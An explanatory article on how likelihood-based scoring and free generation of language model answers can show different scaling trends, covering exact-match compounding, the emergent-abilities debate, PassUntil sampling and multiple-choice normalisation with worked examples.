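# Whether likelihood scoring and free generation show the same scaling trends

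## How a language model's answers are scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Developers build these models at many sizes and test how well each one recalls facts, does arithmetic, writes code or, in safety work, refuses dangerous requests. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Testers can grade a benchmark question in two broad ways. In likelihood scoring, the tester supplies the answer and records the probability the model assigns to it. In free generation, the model writes its own answer and the tester checks it. Both methods draw on the same probabilities but calculate scores from them differently, so they may not show the same trend as models grow.

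### From text to probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common English words are mostly one token each, while words in other languages are often split into more. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. For any context, the model returns a next-token distribution, which gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. In the textbook's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for".

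Pretraining adjusts the network on an enormous body of text so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a token at *p* = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, a token at *p* = 0.01 adds 4.6, and a token at *p* = 1 adds nothing. The loss is therefore a likelihood score, computed on ordinary text rather than on answers to questions. Researchers also often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, or bits per byte. Bits per byte uses base-2 logarithms and divides the sum by the length of the text in bytes, which lets researchers compare models that split text into different tokens.

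To write text, the model uses a rule to choose a token from the distribution, appends that token to the context, computes a new distribution, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, sharpens or flattens the distribution by raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At *T* = 1 the distribution is unchanged, and as *T* approaches 0 sampling approaches greedy decoding.

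A model that has only been pretrained, usually called a base model, continues text. Given a question, it may well answer, since answers often follow questions in its training data, but it may also write a second question. Instruction tuning trains a model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, after which it will normally just answer. This difference affects scoring because a base model can give a right answer a high probability and still fail to write it in a form that a checker recognises. Testers reduce the problem by putting a few solved examples in the prompt ("few-shot" prompting) to show the model the expected format.

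In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) draw on their work developing the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing library. They consider likelihoods particularly useful for small, weak or base models, and generation more representative of how people use a model. Sometimes testers can only grade the generated text, because many commercial interfaces provide few or no token probabilities.

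### One answer under every score

Jurafsky and Martin use the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" to show a model producing "Charles" and then "Darwin". Suppose a benchmark lists three options for this question, "Charles Darwin", "Huxley" and "Wallace", and each surname is a single token. With invented numbers, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Charles" as the first token of its answer, 0.35 to "Huxley" and 0.05 to "Wallace". After "Charles", it assigns 0.5 to "Darwin" and 0.01 to each of fifty other surnames. The answer ends with the surname.

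The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the probability of "Charles Darwin" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The probabilities of "Huxley" and "Wallace" stay at 0.35 and 0.05. The remaining 0.30 is split among other answers that begin with "Charles", such as "Charles Dickens" and "Charles Lyell", at 0.006 each.

In the table, *p* is the probability of a complete answer, and *q* is that probability divided by the total probability of the three listed options.

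| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | *p* = product of the token probabilities | 0.30 |
| Log-likelihood | log *p* = sum of the log token probabilities | −1.20 |
| Loss per token | −log *p* ÷ number of tokens | 0.60 |
| Option ranking | 1 if the correct option has the highest *p* of those listed, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Choice-normalised probability | *q* = *p* ÷ sum of *p* over the listed options | 0.43 |
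| Brier score | sum over options of (*t* − *q*)², with *t* = 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others | 0.58 |
| Exact match, greedy decoding | 1 if the written text equals the reference, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Exact match, one sample at *T* = 1 | *p*, on average | 0.30 |
| Pass-at-5 | 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ | 0.83 |

Option ranking marks the model wrong because "Huxley" has a probability of 0.35 and "Charles Darwin" has 0.30. Greedy decoding produces "Charles Darwin" and is marked correct, although the model is the same in both rows. Greedy decoding never compares whole answers. At the first step it picks "Charles" over "Huxley" because "Charles" has a probability of 0.6, which combines the probabilities of fifty-one different people called Charles. Option ranking compares finished answers, so it counts only Darwin's share of that 0.6.

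Either option ranking or greedy decoding can be the harsher test. If the probabilities stayed the same but the right answer were "Huxley", option ranking would mark the model right, even though greedy decoding would produce the wrong name.

To get the log-likelihood, as Biderman and colleagues set out, the tester joins the question and the supplied answer into one string and runs the model over it once. That single pass yields a distribution at every position. The tester looks up the log-probability of each answer token at its own position and adds them:

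log P(*y* | *x*) = Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. The tester can use the same pass to determine whether greedy decoding would have produced the answer, by checking that each answer token was the most probable one at its position. Exact match against a fixed string can therefore be scored without having the model generate text. It differs from the log-likelihood in that it depends only on whether each token ranked first, not on how much probability the token had.

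*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes multiple-choice scoring as a series of calculations that starts with the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Exponentiating this gives the sequence probability, with no loss of information. Dividing that by the total for the listed options gives the choice-normalised probability, which in the example is 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. The wrong options enter the calculation at this step. The final step gives either option-ranking accuracy, which depends only on which option ranks first, or the Brier score, which depends on the size of each option's probability. The Brier score for the example is (1 − 0.43)² + (0 − 0.50)² + (0 − 0.07)², or 0.58, where lower is better. A model that split its probability evenly over three options would score 0.67, so by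 this measure the model does slightly better than guessing on a question it gets wrong under option ranking.

In the sampling rows, likelihood scoring and free generation give the same score on average at temperature 1 if only one string counts as correct, because the chance that a single sample matches that string is exactly the sequence probability. The scores differ once the tester lowers the temperature. At *T* = 0.5, the same model writes "Charles Darwin" about 73% of the time. They also differ when the grader accepts several wordings, because the probability of the reference string does not include the probability of other right answers, such as "Darwin" and "Charles Robert Darwin".

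Pass-at-*k* gives credit if any of *k* samples is right. If the samples are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which leads to the formula in the table. For a whole benchmark, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to each question and then averages the results. Averaging *p* first can give a different result because the formula is not linear in *p*. For example, if one question has a *p* of 0.6 and another has a *p* of 0, their mean pass-at-5 is 0.49, but applying the formula to their average *p* of 0.3 gives 0.83.

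Likelihood scoring is popular partly because it takes less computation than generation. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) report in *From Understanding to Generation* that computing the log-likelihood of a given answer takes one pass through the model, and ranking options takes one pass per option. Generation takes one pass per token, and an answer may be hundreds of tokens long.

### Corrections for length and wording

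Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so raw likelihoods favour short answers. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* describes the usual remedies, which are to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, divide it by the number of bytes, or subtract the log-probability the model assigns to the answer without the question. The last measures how much the question raises the answer's probability.

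These corrections can change the result. "Charles Darwin" scores −0.60 per token and −0.09 per byte, while "Huxley" scores −1.05 and −0.17, so option ranking now chooses Darwin under either rule. The phrase "the model's multiple-choice answer" is therefore incomplete until the tester names the rule. Dividing by length can also overcorrect and favour long options, because their later tokens are often close to certain once the first few are in place. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a "probability" computed from corrected scores is no longer a probability that the model assigns to anything.

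A model may also split its probability among several phrasings of the same answer, even though the benchmark lists only one. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues give the example of "bath" and "bathtub" in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, and call this suspected effect surface form competition. If it occurs, scoring only the listed phrasing understates what the model would get right in its own words.

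For free generation, most graders first use a pattern-matching rule to extract the answer from the model's text. If the rule expects only a name and the model writes a full sentence, the grader can mark a correct answer wrong. The score then partly measures how well the model follows the expected format.

### Three comparisons that look alike

When two scores for one benchmark disagree, it matters a great deal what else differed between them.

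Rescoring means applying a different grading rule to the same outputs. For example, a tester might grade a model's written answers to a thousand sums by exact match, then grade the same answers by the share of correct digits. Switching from option ranking to the Brier score is also rescoring, because both use the same option probabilities.

A tester can keep the model, prompt and question the same and change only the reading, meaning what the tester takes from the model. This can be either the probability the model gives to a supplied answer or the text the model writes. The disagreement over "Charles Darwin" comes from this kind of change.

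A change of task alters the prompt or what the model may write before it answers. Qian and colleagues distinguish three ways of posing a multiple-choice question. In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question without the answer options, and the tester scores each full answer as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists lettered options and the tester scores the letters. A hybrid format lists the options without letters and scores the full answers. A small model may give the right answer the highest score in the cloze format but fail to pick its letter in the multiple-choice format. This failure comes from handling letters, so it would remain even if the tester used likelihoods throughout.

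Written reasoning is a larger change of the same sort. Once the model has written some reasoning *r*, its final answer depends on the question and on *r* together. The overall chance of a given answer is then an average over everything the model might have written first:

P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(*r* | question) × P(answer | question, *r*)

The probability a model assigns to an answer placed directly after the question can be very different from how often the model reaches that answer in free generation. For a long multiplication, that probability may be close to zero even if the model gets the product right nearly every time when it can work through the steps.

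Published tables sometimes combine results from different tasks and scoring methods. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) ranked options by length-normalised likelihood for models with public weights. They could not obtain token probabilities for closed models, so they listed the options for those models and required a numeral inside a tag, counting any other output as wrong. This is a reasonable way to test both kinds of model, but a gap between an open and a closed model in such a table reflects differences in the task and the scoring method as well as in the models.

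Strictly, comparing the scaling trends of likelihood scoring and free generation means changing only how an answer is obtained from the model. The grading rule also matters, because every written answer has to be graded and a coarse rule can change the shape of a scaling curve by itself. Changing the task confounds the comparison, but this is hard to avoid in practice because the prompt that suits a base model scored on fixed options is seldom the prompt anyone would give a chat model.

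### Scaling curves and their shapes

A scaling curve plots a score against model size, the amount of training data, or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Schaeffer and colleagues use the standard approximation for compute, *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and a rise that looks abrupt may cover a tenfold increase in compute.

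Loss tends to fall smoothly as compute increases. A common way to predict benchmark scores, which Truong and colleagues call the traditional one, has two stages. The first fits the loss on the benchmark's correct answers as a power law in compute, *L* ≈ α*C*^(−β) + γ, where γ is the loss that remains however much compute is added. The second converts loss into a score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. A smooth fall in loss can therefore produce scores that barely change over a wide range of compute and then rise quickly.

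An S-curve seen only in part looks like a different shape. Models that all sit on its lower end give a flat line, and the height of that line depends on the score: about 33% for option ranking with three options, where guessing earns something, and close to 0% for exact match on free text. Models on either side of the steep part give a jump. When smaller models' scores gave no warning of an ability that larger models have, researchers speak of an emergent ability, and they dispute how many such jumps come from the choice of score. Some curves run the wrong way. Inverse scaling means that performance worsens with size. A U-shaped curve falls and then recovers, and an inverted U rises and then declines. (For loss and the Brier score, where lower is better, all these pictures turn upside down.)

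The same model can be at different points on these shapes, depending on the score. Suppose the next larger model gives "Darwin" a probability of 0.6 after "Charles", where the smaller one gave 0.5, and all else is equal. The log-likelihood rises from −1.20 to −1.02, and pass-at-5 rises from 0.83 to 0.89. Option ranking changes from wrong to right, because the correct answer's probability of 0.36 is now higher than the competing option's 0.35. Greedy exact match stays at 1.

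## Why exact match can jump while token probabilities rise smoothly

Much of the debate over sudden abilities goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey of published results that gave emergent abilities their usual definition and collected dozens of examples. Many came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that many researchers contributed to. In one task, models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² operations), and LaMDA's at 68 billion (about 10²³).

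Flat scores of this kind can mislead developers. Given one solved example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with the same basic design.

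### Loss improved before the scores did

An appendix to the same survey contains evidence that the improvement may be more gradual than it looks. Wei and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers, alongside the usual scores, for six BIG-Bench tasks that looked emergent in LaMDA. The model writes its answer in three of the tasks (a modified form of arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words), and the other three are multiple-choice. The researchers reasoned that if the loss stayed flat while the score was at chance, the smaller models were not getting better at the task, but if the loss fell, they were improving in a way that the score did not measure.

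The loss fell on all six tasks. On the three where models had to write out their answers, those trained with up to about 10²² operations got nearly everything wrong, yet the larger of these models gave the right answers more probability than the smaller ones. These three tasks compare likelihood scoring with free generation on the same models and questions, and the two curves have different shapes.

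On each generative task, however, the loss began to fall faster at about the scale where scores for generated answers began to rise sharply. Wei and colleagues call this bend in the loss curve an "elbow". They concluded that exact match could hide steady progress, but that the loss did not explain why the scores jumped or let them predict the scale at which the jump would occur.

### How small gains per token compound

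Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the observation into a formula, a year before Schaeffer's paper on multiple-choice scoring. They suppose that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters, *N*:

loss per token = (*N*/*c*)^α

Here *c* is a constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks towards zero as the model grows. Since the loss is −log *p*, the probability of getting one token right is

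*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

An answer of *L* tokens counts as an exact match only if every token is right. If each token has about the same probability and errors are independent, then

exact match ≈ *p*ᴸ = exp(−*L* × (*N*/*c*)^α)

The table applies this to a five-token answer. The model sizes assume α = −0.5, an invented value.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Probability of each token, *p* | Exact match, *p*⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − *p*) |
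|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 3.8 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 43 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 520 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

When the per-token probability *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, exact match gains 14 percentage points. When *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, it gains 42. At lower values, tripling *p* from 0.1 to 0.3 raises exact match only from 0.00001 to 0.002, and both scores would appear as zero on most tests. By contrast, the expected number of wrong tokens falls by exactly one for every 0.2 rise in *p*.

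Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

On the usual logarithmic axis for model size, a longer answer (a larger *L*) shifts the curve in this formula to the right without making it steeper. With α = −0.5, a model has to be 25 times larger to get five-token answers right as often as the smaller model gets one-token answers right. Long answers look more emergent because more of the tested models fall on the flat early part of the curve. The steepness depends on α, which determines how fast the loss falls. Slides from ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026) include a nearly vertical curve from the same formula,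 but it requires an exponent of 10 in size, at which the probability of a single token would jump just as abruptly.

### Tests too small to register a success

Even a low exact-match rate should be above zero, and a large enough test would detect it. If the probability of getting each token right is *p* = 0.3, a five-token answer is correct about once in 410 attempts, so a 100-question test will show no correct answers about 78% of the time. A better model with *p* = 0.4 succeeds about four times as often, but it would still score zero on about 36% of such tests. A tester would need about 1,230 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the weaker model.

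Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution, which they define as one divided by the number of test questions. They add that researchers also have few large models to test, so data points are sparse along the model-size axis. When they ran their experiments, OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest two differ in size by a factor of 26, so if the steep part of a curve falls between them, researchers can't see how it rises.

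### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. They had the four models write answers to problems that multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers or added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. By exact match, performance jumped with model size when the correct answer had four or five digits. They then regraded the same answers by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the written answer into the correct one. The last column of the table above gives the expected distance if the model makes only substitutions. By this score, the models improved gradually with size.

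"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports an arithmetic test that kept exact match but used more questions. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as *p*ᴸ implies. The small models could already solve some of the problems, but too rarely for the earlier tests to detect. This result is stronger evidence than the paper's other arithmetic result because a more lenient score can't explain it.

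"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published results for other model families, so its second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench. It gave each combination of task, metric and model family an "emergence score", which is the gap between the highest and lowest results divided by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed signs of emergence. Only 4 of the 39 appeared in Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent BIG-Bench tasks. Exact match and "Multiple Choice Grade", BIG-Bench's name for option-ranking accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases on that list.

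Sudden jumps appear in free generation scored by exact match and in likelihood scoring that ranks answer options. Both scores give full credit or none. Compounding over tokens does not explain the jumps in option ranking, which also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without a base rate. Exact match and option ranking are very common ways to score a benchmark, so they would account for most of the jumps even if jumps were equally likely under every metric. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other scores for the same task did not jump. They also used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's option-ranking accuracy had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, count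 only three tasks in this demonstration and note that one of them was not emergent under the original score either.

Berti and colleagues also consider the emergence score too strict, since Schaeffer and colleagues required a value above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. However, some apparent jumps may be due to chance alone, because researchers have so many curves to search. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations, far fewer than the roughly one million that Schaeffer and colleagues report.

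In the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small image networks called autoencoders, which compress a picture and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff, that share rose sharply at a certain network size. They got similar curves from networks that classify handwritten characters and digits when they gave credit only if the network labelled every image in a set correctly. The experiment shows that the choice of score alone can produce a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

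In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that "metric choice is likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the NeurIPS version later that year, they weakened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and acknowledged that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. Their experiments support only the narrower claim.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

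In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) accept the point about resolution but reject the change of metric, because a smooth substitute score does not explain why the score people care about rises so suddenly. Their method, PassUntil, keeps the original pass-or-fail test and samples far more answers. For each question, the model writes answers until *r* of them pass. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. They usually set *r* to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts.

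They trained two series of models from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on HumanEval (short programming problems) and two BIG-Bench tasks, reasoning about dates and naming a film from a string of emojis, which is a standard example of emergence. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded in about one in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with size. The rise followed the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, in which the success rate is exp(−*cN*^(−α)), with α now positive. Under this formula, a plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log *N* is a straight line, and the plots for all three tasks were close to straight.

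Hu and colleagues used the line to forecast the results of the 2.4-billion-parameter model from models of up to 1.5 billion. Their method fits a separate curve to each question. Their best-known forecast, for HumanEval, was off by 0.05% of the true value, the smallest error of four. The other three were off by 2.9% on HumanEval with the second series of models, 1.7% on dates and 19% on emojis. A simpler fit to the average over all questions was off by 9% to 21%. The target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one fitted, so this is a short extrapolation.

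The estimates for small models are probably also too high. When sampling stops at the first success, early successes pull the average estimate up. If the true success rate is 1%, the estimate 1/*K* averages about 4.7%. Stopping at the second success instead lowers the average to about twice the true rate. This bias affects the curve's height more than its shape, because the excess changes slowly with the success rate.

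GPT-3's jump in accuracy on three-digit addition fits the same straight line fairly well. Berti and colleagues give the accuracy as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, and call the contrast with the smooth loss "stark". In Hu and colleagues' coordinates, a line through the first two points gives about 72% at 175 billion. Rounding in the two small scores could move that to anywhere between 60% and 83%, a range that includes the actual 80%. However, a forecaster would have needed to choose those coordinates beforehand, and one well-known case is weak evidence.

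Other tasks did not fit the formula. Hu and colleagues ran PassUntil on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require the model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate increasingly outpaced the formula, an effect they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The curves are rough because each task had only 20 questions.

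The acceleration is hard to reconcile with the view that jumps come from multiplying the success rates of many steps. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the formula at its own rate, the success rate for the whole chain grows more slowly than the formula predicts as models get larger, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over at some size. This explanation fits their curves, though they call their check of it superficial.

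### Objections to the smoothing argument

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. Multiplying the token probabilities is still valid as long as each is conditioned on the correct earlier tokens. The error comes from using one average value of *p* for every token of every question. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with a probability of 0.99 per token, and half are hard, with 0.41. The average is 0.7, and the formula gives an exact match of 0.17 for five-token answers. The true figure is 0.48, nearly all of it from the easy half. A smooth average loss can therefore accompany quite different exact-match curves, depending on how difficulty is distributed across questions. Fitting each question separately, as Hu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

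Partial credit may also not be meaningful. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei considers a user asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but Wei argues that giving it partial credit does little to test whether the model can add, and that any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues make the same objection to edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so an answer of 2724 is one edit away from correct but wrong by 7,000.

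This objection is right about what users need, but it may not matter for forecasting. A score of no practical interest is still useful if it rises smoothly and reliably tracks a score people care about. Wei agrees that a substitute score that predicted exact match would be very significant, but had seen no substantial evidence of one. The PassUntil forecasts came close to providing that evidence, though only over a short range and partly by using the loss on reference answers.

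Windows on Theory questions whether every emergent ability is a mirage, because real tasks are all-or-nothing. A long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, and the steps may be unclear until someone has solved the task. A developer could then know the next model's loss precisely and still be unable to predict which new tasks it will solve.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one commenter objected that researchers chose accuracy and similar scores before they knew how models would scale, but picked the smoothing scores after seeing the jumps. The commenter argued that anyone who already has a rising curve can find a transformation that straightens it, and that doing so doesn't help predict the next curve. Another commenter replied that edit distance and the Brier score are hardly contrived, because giving credit for nearly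 correct answers is an obvious idea, and teachers may avoid it mainly because it takes more work. That commenter also made a testable prediction that most benchmarks would keep showing gradual progress under these two scores. Someone later asked what the scores had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since.

The hindsight objection is strong against edit distance, which Schaeffer and colleagues introduced to explain jumps that others had already reported. It is weaker against log-likelihood, which developers train models to increase and which researchers were plotting against scale well before this dispute. It does not apply to the result from the larger arithmetic test, which kept the original metric.

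The jumps remained when Wei and colleagues tried partial credit in 2022. They regraded three writing tasks with every metric BIG-Bench provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that these metrics are also far from linear. BLEU, for instance, multiplies the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero however many single words are right. In their simulations, raising the error rate per token from 5% to 10% made ROUGE fall sharply.

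Wei points out that on phonetic transliteration the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink that would have been hard to predict. The derivation assumes that the loss falls smoothly, so it cannot explain such a kink. Later researchers have also reported that scores start to rise once the loss falls below certain thresholds, and that training runs that differ only in their random seed can end up with very different abilities.

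Berti and colleagues argue that jumps remain in the plots published by Schaeffer and colleagues. Under edit distance, several GPT-3 curves are uneven, although Schaeffer and colleagues call them smooth. The plots for the larger test set have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Berti and colleagues also note that Schaeffer's team compares the formula with the data by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests.

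The paper contains a reply to the second of these points. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that accuracy would improve in a way "commensurate with the predictable nonlinear effect of the chosen metric", which allows for a steep rise. On a logarithmic axis, a reader can check whether the small models' accuracies match the formula, whereas on a linear axis they would all look like zero. A large rise in accuracy is therefore compatible with the explanation, although Schaeffer and colleagues invite the objection by writing in their captions that emergent abilities "evaporate". The lack of a quantitative fit is a more serious gap. With four model sizes, the largest two differing 26-fold, it would be hard to distinguish the formula from other curves that start low and end high.

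### Regraded answers and likelihoods

None of the paper's tests on language models compares likelihood scoring with free generation. Regrading GPT-3's sums by edit distance and replacing LaMDA's option-ranking accuracy with the Brier score both change how the same results are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues did not compare the probability GPT-3 assigned to each correct sum with how often it wrote that sum. Their formula links token probabilities to written answers, and the evidence for that link is that the curves have about the predicted shape.

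When a model samples at temperature 1 and only one string is acceptable, its average exact-match score is by definition the probability it assigns to that string. Under greedy decoding, the score on any one question is 0 until the correct token is the most probable at every position, and 1 after that. If the probability of a correct one-token answer rises from 0.49 to 0.51 against a single alternative, the model's output changes from wrong to right with hardly any change in likelihood. The average over many questions rises gradually only if different questions flip at different model sizes. If most of them flip at around the same size, greedy exact match will jump even on one-token answers, where there are no per-token probabilities to multiply together.

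Hu and colleagues give two more reasons why they had to sample answers instead of calculating success rates from token probabilities. First, a problem can have several valid answers. This matters a great deal for code, where a model may pass every test with a program quite unlike the reference. Second, a single string can correspond to several token sequences. With GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, "123" can be one, two or three tokens. They plotted loss on the reference solution against the measured success rate for individual HumanEval problems and found that the two were related, but problems with the same loss could have different success rates.

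## How wrong options separate likelihood from multiple-choice accuracy

Wrong options affect multiple-choice accuracy no matter how short the answers are. In a 2024 paper on multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect by checking how closely the score still tracked training compute at each step from log-likelihood to accuracy.

### From log-likelihood to a mark

In an invented example, a smaller and a larger model score the two listed options for a question. The smaller model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.015, while the larger model gives the correct option 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05. Both models assign the remaining probability to unlisted text.

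| Score | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −3.91 | −3.22 | better |
| Probability of the correct option, *p* | 0.02 | 0.04 | better |
| Choice-normalised probability, *q* | 0.57 | 0.44 | worse |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.62 | worse |
| Option ranking | 1 | 0 | worse |

Exponentiating the log-likelihood keeps the two models in the same order. However, equal steps in log-likelihood become equal multiples of probability, so a trend that is a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

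Dividing by the total for the listed options brings in the wrong option's probability, but it also discards the total. The larger model puts 9% of its probability on the listed options and the smaller one only 3.5%, but neither 0.57 nor 0.44 reflects that. If *W* is the combined probability of the wrong options, then

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *p* / *W*

so *q* rises only when *p* grows by a larger factor than *W*. Here *p* doubled while *W* more than tripled.

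Option ranking ignores the margin, so 0.51 against 0.49 scores the same as 0.99 against 0.01. With two options, the correct option's probability, *q*, is enough to determine whether the model is right, but with more options it often is not. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a four-option question where the correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the whole 0.6. With *K* options, a *q* above 1/2 guarantees a right answer, and a *q* below 1/*K*, the share from an even split, guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, which are 0.25 and 0.5 for four options, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

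Free generation need not follow the multiple-choice score. When sampling at temperature 1, the smaller model in the table writes the correct answer 2% of the time and the larger one 4%. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 64% to 87%. The sampled score therefore moves with the log-likelihood, while option ranking moves the other way. (Greedy decoding would probably score zero for both models, since over 90% of the probability lies outside the list.)

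### Correlations question by question

Schaeffer and colleagues scored five families of models with public weights on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out how often wrong options interfere in practice. They grouped the models into six series. One has nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Another has seven Cerebras-GPT models, with more training data for the larger models. Each of the other four has between 6 and 13 copies of a single model, saved at different points in its training.

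Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between training compute and the score on each question within each series, whereas most scaling studies first average the score over a whole benchmark. Their main example uses Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if the score rises with every increase in compute, however unevenly. They then counted the questions with a correlation above a given threshold.

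On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct option. Exponentiating the log-likelihood did not change this share, because it preserves rank. The share fell to about 40% with choice-normalised probability, stayed almost the same with the Brier score, and fell again with accuracy.

The order was much the same on other benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the scores for every combination of benchmark, model series and summary statistic. The predicted order held in at least 82% of cases with Pearson's correlation, 86% with Spearman's and 90% with Kendall's.

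The correlations for accuracy are low partly because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. If the four smallest of eight models get a question wrong and the four largest get it right, Spearman's correlation is 0.87. If only the largest gets it right, the correlation is 0.58, even though accuracy never fell as the models grew. If every model gets it right, the correlation is undefined.

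The drop from 90% to 40% does not have this problem, because *p* and *q* both vary continuously. This drop is the paper's best evidence that the wrong options are responsible. But each correlation uses only 6 to 13 points, and most of the series vary training amount rather than model size.

### Why the Brier score does not help

The Brier score is continuous, and using it removed the jumps from LaMDA's multiple-choice results in the 2023 paper on emergence. But it uses only the choice-normalised probabilities, so it cannot recover the information that normalisation discards. If a larger model multiplied the probability of every listed option by ten, the log-likelihood of the correct one would rise by 2.3, but the Brier score would not change.

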